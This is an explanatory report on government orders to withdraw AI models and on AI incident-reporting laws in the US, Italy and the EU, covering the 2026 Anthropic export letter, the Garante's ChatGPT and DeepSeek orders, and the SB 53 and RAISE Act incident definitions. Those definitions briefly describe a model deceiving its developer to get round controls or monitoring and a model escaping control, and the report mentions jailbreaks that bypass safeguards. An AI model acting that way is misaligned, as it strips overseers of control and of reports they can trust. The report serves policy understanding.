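# Government orders to withdraw AI models, and what AI companies report to regulators

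## How governments restrict AI models and what companies report

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, saying it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. The public regained access to it on 1 July.

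Governments can restrict an AI model in several ways, which differ in who decides and what a company risks by refusing to comply. Officials also depend heavily on information from companies, which provide it partly because the law requires it and partly because they have agreed to.

### Hosted models and published weights

An AI model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many leading companies keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model, which is then called a hosted model. The user types into a website or an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls on another), and the company's servers return an answer. Because users have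 no copy of the model and every request passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can end access within minutes by refusing requests.

Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later take down the download page, but existing copies still run without any contact with the developer. A government can forbid companies on its territory to offer such a model, but it cannot recall copies in private hands or abroad, so a restriction on weights is fully effective only if it comes before publication.

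Model withdrawal means ending access to a model already in use, for some users or for all. Withdrawing a hosted model from everyone is technically easier than withdrawing it from some users, because a partial withdrawal requires the provider to know who its users are. An order aimed at one group of users can therefore end access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the worldwide shutdown in June to the company's lack of a reliable way to check nationality in real time.

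### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. Some train the model to decline dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and block those they classify as harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic sets its own to block many requests that are probably innocent so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks.

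Safeguards matter to regulators because a company can release the same model as two products with different levels of protection. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. If someone can bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the two products become more alike. How much more depends on the jailbreak, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed scale for judging that. Anthropic pointed out that governments also had no agreed standard for when to act. The company had an interest in saying so, since its case against the shutdown rested on the jailbreak being minor.

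### Four ways to restrict a model

A state can restrict a model by a binding order, a licence requirement, a request, or a condition in a voluntary agreement.

A binding order comes from an authority empowered by statute, which decides alone, subject to the courts. European data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data, which for a chatbot may amount to a shutdown. The EU's AI Act also targets the models themselves. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of the act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose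 AI models* on ai-act-law.eu. The request is therefore in practice an order backed by fines, although only the provider can carry it out. In the United States, a bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A licence requirement allows an activity only with government permission. If it takes effect immediately, a company without a licence must stop, so the effect at first is much like a ban. The June letter imposed this kind of requirement. Anthropic described it as a directive to suspend access, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it legally required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models.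 The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export".

The letter relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It is disputed whether either ground covers remote use of a hosted model.

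BIS can impose a licence requirement on everyone by publishing a rule, or on one company by privately notifying it in an "is-informed letter". The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need their formal sign-off. He also said that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies that violate a licence requirement can face fines under the 2018 act, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether.

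When officials ask a company to delay a model or to open it first to a few customers (a staged release), the company formally makes the decision, and no statute punishes a refusal. Mayer Brown describes a case from 26 June 2026, when another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials can also apply pressure publicly, as when the White House called on Meta that same month to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

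The government's other powers affect how freely a company can choose whether to come forward. A member of the House committee asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to do so. According to S&P Global, he answered that any developer thinking of skipping the voluntary route already knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of its models. His remark makes it hard to treat a request from Washington as wholly separate from the government's licensing power.

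A condition in a voluntary agreement binds a company only because the company has accepted it. The agency and the developer negotiate the terms, and a developer that declines to sign, or later withdraws, ordinarily loses the relationship but pays no fine. The main US example comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them, and could choose those partners together with officials. The section creating the framework states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. However, another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control, so the disclaimer does not protect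 companies from the use of those powers.

Outsiders have trouble judging what companies have agreed to under the framework. The White House finished it in August 2026 but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed promises at the White House on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing them. Under European law, if a provider offers the Commission commitments to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), Article 93 allows the Commission to make them binding by decision and close the matter.

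### Four kinds of reporting

Companies report to governments before a release, after an incident, at regular intervals, and on demand.

In the EU, providers of the most advanced AI models are legally required to notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one, according to the Commission's account of the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. The US federal equivalent is voluntary and involves access to models more than written reports. Developers give government staff a model to test, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing lets the government gather its own evidence instead of relying only on the company's, as it would with a written notice.

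Whether a company must report an incident depends on whether the event meets a legal definition. Article 55 of the EU act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both definitions mostly cover harm, such as deaths or injuries, although California's also covers a model that deceives its own developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody will usually meet neither definition, but companies can still report one voluntarily. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards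 it builds in response.

Some reports are due regularly, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under the California act, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries can cover models the public has never seen.

On-demand reporting starts when an authority requests information. In the United States, authorities usually use a subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. In the EU, they use an information request under *Article 91* (European Commission). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Sources differ on the maximum fine for failing to answer. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power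 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives 1% of turnover, but the summary in the European Commission's *Article 101* gives 3% or €15 million, the same as for other breaches. The Commission's figure is more reliable because it is official.

### Which bodies can compel a company

Seven bodies recur in the cases from 2023 to 2026. Most of them can only test, advise or receive reports.

| Body | Part of | Main role | Can it compel an AI company? |
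|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | US Commerce Department | Runs export controls | Yes, through licence requirements |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements | No |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Advises on and coordinates cybersecurity policy | No |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | White House | Advises the president on science and technology | No |
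| Office of Emergency Services | State of California | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | No; the state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report |
| AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models | Yes, through information requests, evaluations, required measures and fines |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | UK government | Tests models with developers' cooperation | No |

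BIS and CAISI both belong to the US Department of Commerce. CAISI examines models and BIS restricts them, so a company that volunteers a model for testing is showing it to a department that can restrict it. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of the Anthropic models, he replied that CAISI was responsible for assessments, S&P Global reported. The department gave CAISI the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would give CAISI its own statute, which it did not have when the House Science Committee advanced the bill.

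The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) have influence but no legal power over companies. Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director and the president's assistant for science and technology, who is usually also the head of OSTP. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports but cannot order a company to take a model offline. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting law.

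The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the widest formal powers of the seven. According to Christoph, it can first demand documents, then evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if necessary, and then require measures up to a recall. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks fall short. A lack of resources may also limit the office's use of these powers. Christoph considers it badly under-resourced for its task and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

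UK AISI has no comparable authority. The British government created it in 2023 without passing a law, and it tests what developers agree to show it. Anthropic says UK AISI was among the bodies that spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. UK AISI had no legal power to stop the release.

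## 2023 to early 2026: the first orders against chatbots

The first orders against chatbots came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which restricted OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Both times it named the articles of law it relied on, limited the restriction to people in Italy and published the order, whereas the US letter of June 2026 stayed private. The Garante gave OpenAI a written list of conditions for ChatGPT's return but gave DeepSeek none, and DeepSeek's ban was still in force in March 2026.

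### The urgent order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards used to pay for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. The Garante learned of the incident from the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). In that decision it fined OpenAI, partly because the company had not notified it of the breach.

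The breach prompted the inquiry, but the Garante's urgent order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), rested on wider objections. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote that OpenAI did not tell users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data, and that it had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models. He also wrote that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. Stanzione concluded that OpenAI was breaching five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He used Article 58(2)(f), which allows a national authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently.

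Stanzione acted alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for the authority's four-member board. The order would lapse unless the board ratified it at its next meeting, which had to take place within 30 days. The board ratified it on 8 April.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to describe the steps it had taken and to offer a defence. Ignoring the order was a crime under the Italian privacy code, punishable by three months to two years in prison. OpenAI also risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to iubenda's *The Italian Garante has blocked ChatGPT* (2023).

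The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy but let the company decide how. ChatGPT stayed reachable from Italy for much of 31 March, the day the Garante announced the order. casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023) reports that OpenAI disabled it there that evening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company deferred to the Italian government, "though we think we are following all privacy laws". In a notice reproduced in Telangana Today's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT for users in Italy* (2023), OpenAI told users that it had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante", although the Garante had issued an order backed by criminal penalties. The company also refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a Plus subscription in March and paused renewals, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft-owned OpenAI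 blocks access to ChatGPT for users in Italy*.

OpenAI could limit the block to Italy because the order applied to people based on their location, which is easier to establish than their nationality. But the block did not fully match Stanzione's order, which restricted the processing of all personal data of people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected for training. Blocking users in Italy did little for these people, since the same models kept running for everyone else. The Garante did not pursue this gap, and its later demands dealt with notices, objections and corrections rather than retraining.

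### Nine conditions for a return

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its executives spoke with the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Altman attended, and the company promised to be more open about how it handles data and to improve age checks, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI asked the Garante to withdraw the order.

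The Garante kept the order but offered to suspend it. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions with deadlines, and the authority explained them in a press release the next day. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April. It reported on those on 28 April and on the last two over the following months.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data in training and what rights people have | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
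| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a way to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Offered European users a form for objections and erasure requests |
| 3. Give people a way to correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction; accepted requests by email or form |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they first return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
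| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data; rely on consent or "legitimate interest" | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Excluded under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
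| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to begin by 30 September | Listed options on 31 May; named a contractor on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items on 15 May without agreeing them first |

Legitimate interest is a legal ground under the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante let OpenAI choose the ground but kept the power to review that choice.

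Only the first seven conditions determined when ChatGPT could return. The April decision suspended the block as soon as OpenAI met them, without another vote by the board, which gave the company's own report unusual weight. OpenAI sent the report on 28 April and reopened the service the same day, 28 days after the block. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) quotes the company as saying it had "addressed or clarified the issues". The word "clarified" suggests that OpenAI did not concede every point.

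Two of OpenAI's seven replies did not fully meet the order. The company had no working method for correcting false statements about people, and its age gate admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent, although the Garante had asked for one that kept out all minors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that the Garante accepted ChatGPT's return and acknowledged OpenAI's "steps forward", but said its inquiry would continue within a task force of European privacy regulators. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. The Garante had asked for the objection tools to cover at least people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI offered its form to users across the EU.

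### Disputes after the service returned

On 15 May OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied with the requirement for an information campaign. *La Repubblica* had printed an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI had bought notices in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. It had also put up a web page and proposed making an educational video with the regulator. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the regulator in advance. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages. On 22 June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations, that it had too little information to judge the social media plans, and that OpenAI could not use the Garante's logo. OpenAI's failure to carry out the campaign became one of the grounds for the fine.

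Age verification took longer but caused less conflict. In its May letter, OpenAI suggested outside verification companies, Italy's public digital identity system, AI age estimates, credit cards and questions to confirm parental consent. It also noted that European regulators had no common position. The Garante answered that OpenAI had to choose a method itself by September. The company chose Yoti, a British firm that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie, with a reported average error of 1.79 years. Yoti would not pass the underlying data to OpenAI.

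Separately from the conditions, the Garante also used its power to demand information. On 4 April 2023 it asked how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened on 20 March. OpenAI answered on 19 May that it trained its models on public internet pages, licensed material, and text from users and paid trainers, and that it left out websites holding large amounts of personal data. It enclosed an assessment of the privacy risks dated the same day. The first draft of that assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante sent more questions in October, and OpenAI replied in November.

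These answers gave the Garante a written record it could use against the company. It opened sanction proceedings in January 2024, on the 26th according to OpenAI's account in court and on the 29th according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). OpenAI submitted a written defence in March and had a hearing in April.

### The fine and its annulment

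On 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It published the decision on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- given people too little information in its privacy policy;
- lacked a system for checking ages;
- not carried out the information campaign.

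It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante had no authority to issue the fine, and did not rule on the other nine.

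The argument concerned the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country of a company's only or main EU base leads cases where its use of data affects people in several EU countries. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so any national authority could act in its own country. OpenAI told the court that it had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the urgent order. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, after the sanction proceedings had begun but almost nine months before the fine.

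The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before February 2024. It said only continuing violations belonged to the Irish regulator, to which it had sent its files on them. Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under that opinion, if a company acquires an EU base while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only".

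She also had a practical reason. If authority depended on the type of violation, a regulator or court would have to examine the merits before knowing who could hear the case, and several regulators might each end up with part of it. Other European authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

A single judge in a court of first instance issued the judgment, which relies heavily on an opinion she called soft law, meaning it guides courts but is not a primary source of EU law. She divided the legal costs between the parties partly because the questions were new. A higher court could rule differently. The day after the ruling, the Garante could not yet say whether it would appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

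The court did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to pass to the Irish regulator. The court also did not annul the urgent order of March 2023. Its judgment lists urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop, so a national regulator may still be able to halt a chatbot at short notice even when another country's regulator leads.

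The order therefore achieved more than the fine. The commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. The evidence supports crediting the order, since OpenAI's changes followed the Garante's list closely and came within 17 days of it. It is harder to establish that OpenAI would not have acted voluntarily, because regulators elsewhere in Europe were also opening investigations that spring.

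### DeepSeek disputes that EU law applies

The DeepSeek case moved even faster. On 28 January 2025, as millions of people were downloading the app, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and how they trained their system, and gave them 20 days to answer (Garante, 2025). The order dates their letter to 29 January, while the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release announcing the block, says it arrived on the 30th.

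DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. New registrations were limited, which DeepSeek attributed on its site to large-scale attacks on the service.

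The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. In the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the board of the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, held that the companies behind DeepSeek were plainly doing so. It found that they had not cooperated with its inquiry, had no representative in the EU, and had not explained the legal basis for each use of data. Their privacy policy existed only in English, and they stored users' data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires. The board ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The order dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued, which must be a mistake.

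The board used the same legal power as in the ChatGPT case, but it made DeepSeek's restriction "definitive", whereas OpenAI's had been provisional. It also opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide further. Unlike OpenAI, the companies behind DeepSeek received no list of conditions for a return, though the order's findings suggest that the Garante would expect changes such as an EU representative and a fuller privacy policy in Italian. DeepSeek could also challenge the order in an Italian court within 60 days.

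The companies' attitude probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI said it believed it was following the law, but it blocked Italian users and asked for a meeting. DeepSeek took down its app but denied that the Garante had any authority over it, and the Garante called its reply "entirely unsatisfactory". In March 2026, almost 14 months later, the Cross-Border Data Forum said that the ban continued and that the service was effectively excluded from the Italian market. The ban covers only the service that DeepSeek itself runs, not downloaded copies of its models.

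### Agreements with the Irish regulator

The Irish Data Protection Commission has taken a different approach with companies that have their EU base in Ireland. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the regulator, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, and Meta revised its plan. Meta began training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for people to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

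The regulator was more forceful with the social network X. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, which ended the case in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before.

Both Irish cases concerned the data used to build a model, and neither required a company to take a chatbot offline. Meta could change its plan before training began, but OpenAI had to make its changes while its Italian users had no access.

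## 2023 to 2026: how reporting became a legal duty

The first US rule that made AI developers report on their models came from an executive order in 2023 and lasted less than 15 months. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents, and the EU's law also lets the European Commission order a model's withdrawal. All three laws define incidents mainly by the harm they cause, so a developer may not have to tell California that its AI agent broke into another company's server, and developers will rarely have to report a harmless jailbreak to anyone.

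### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to assess the country's defence capacity. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Each company had to describe its training plans, state who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find what harm it can do.

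Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 BIS, the agency that later sent the letter to Anthropic, proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order dealt with training and testing rather than incidents, and it created no power to stop a release, even if a company reported an alarming test result.

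In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so revoking the order did not end them. The department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. By then a developer could keep a training run or a test result from the federal government without breaking any AI reporting rule.

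### Three laws compared

California and New York both adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state later replaced the act's original text with the version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies most of California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

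Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. The code is formally voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* counts it, together with the Commission's guidelines, as the most authoritative reading of the law until a court rules.

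| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
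| Event | "Critical safety incident", of four kinds | The same four kinds | "Serious incident"; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same urgent cases | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases a suitable authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same in urgent cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
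| Contents | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same four items | Act: relevant information and possible corrective measures. Code: also the chain of events, the harm, the response and the root cause |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
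| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to order a withdrawal | None | None | European Commission, under Article 93 |

### What counts as an incident in California and New York

Both state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
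- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

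These thresholds exclude many incidents. If a foreign state stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. In its proposals for amending SB 53, LawAI also criticises the deception category, because developers cannot confidently judge whether an event shows a "materially increased" risk. It would replace such judgements with a list of events that developers can observe, such as the theft of unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack, and make each reportable whether or not it causes harm. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because those that do not look for incidents will have fewer to report.

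LawAI also objects that SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while more efficient training methods will probably produce very capable models below that threshold. It therefore wants the reporting duty to cover every general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including those still in training. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

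The two states differ most on timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of that second condition, a company in New York does not get more time by putting off its own conclusion.

A report can be very short in either state. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each one, but SB 53 does not let it demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The developer may choose whether to amend its report later. New York's new office has more authority, because it can make rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident. Both states allow officials to share reports with other parts of government. LawAI points out that California's act does not authorize sharing them with other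 developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

In both states, all frontier developers must report, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to "large" ones, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would break the law by not reporting, though the attorney general could not seek the act's civil penalty.

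Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They can face penalties if they fail to follow it or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who work on such risks if they report evidence of a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Officials can therefore learn of problems that a company has not reported.

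This approach relies heavily on developers' own honesty and expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends it as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. The report argues that acting too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. It also accepts that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The current definition makes that difficult because it excludes most of the early warnings officials could learn from.

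New York adds something close to a registration system. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The statement must name the company's main owners and three contacts for officials. After a hearing, a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a business with $500 million in revenue. The act does not authorise the office to order the company to take its model offline.

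In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must report incidents to both a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Law firms describe the starting date differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that audits and some other duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028.

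### Federal pre-emption and stricter state rules

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act a week after the president issued an order aimed at overriding such laws. According to Government Technology, states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to remove one.

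By June 2026 it had begun pursuing both routes, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, and members of both parties had released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Neither directly threatened the reporting duties at that point, since the Colorado law concerns discrimination by algorithms and the bill was only a discussion draft. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still described SB 53 as a law that California was beginning to implement.

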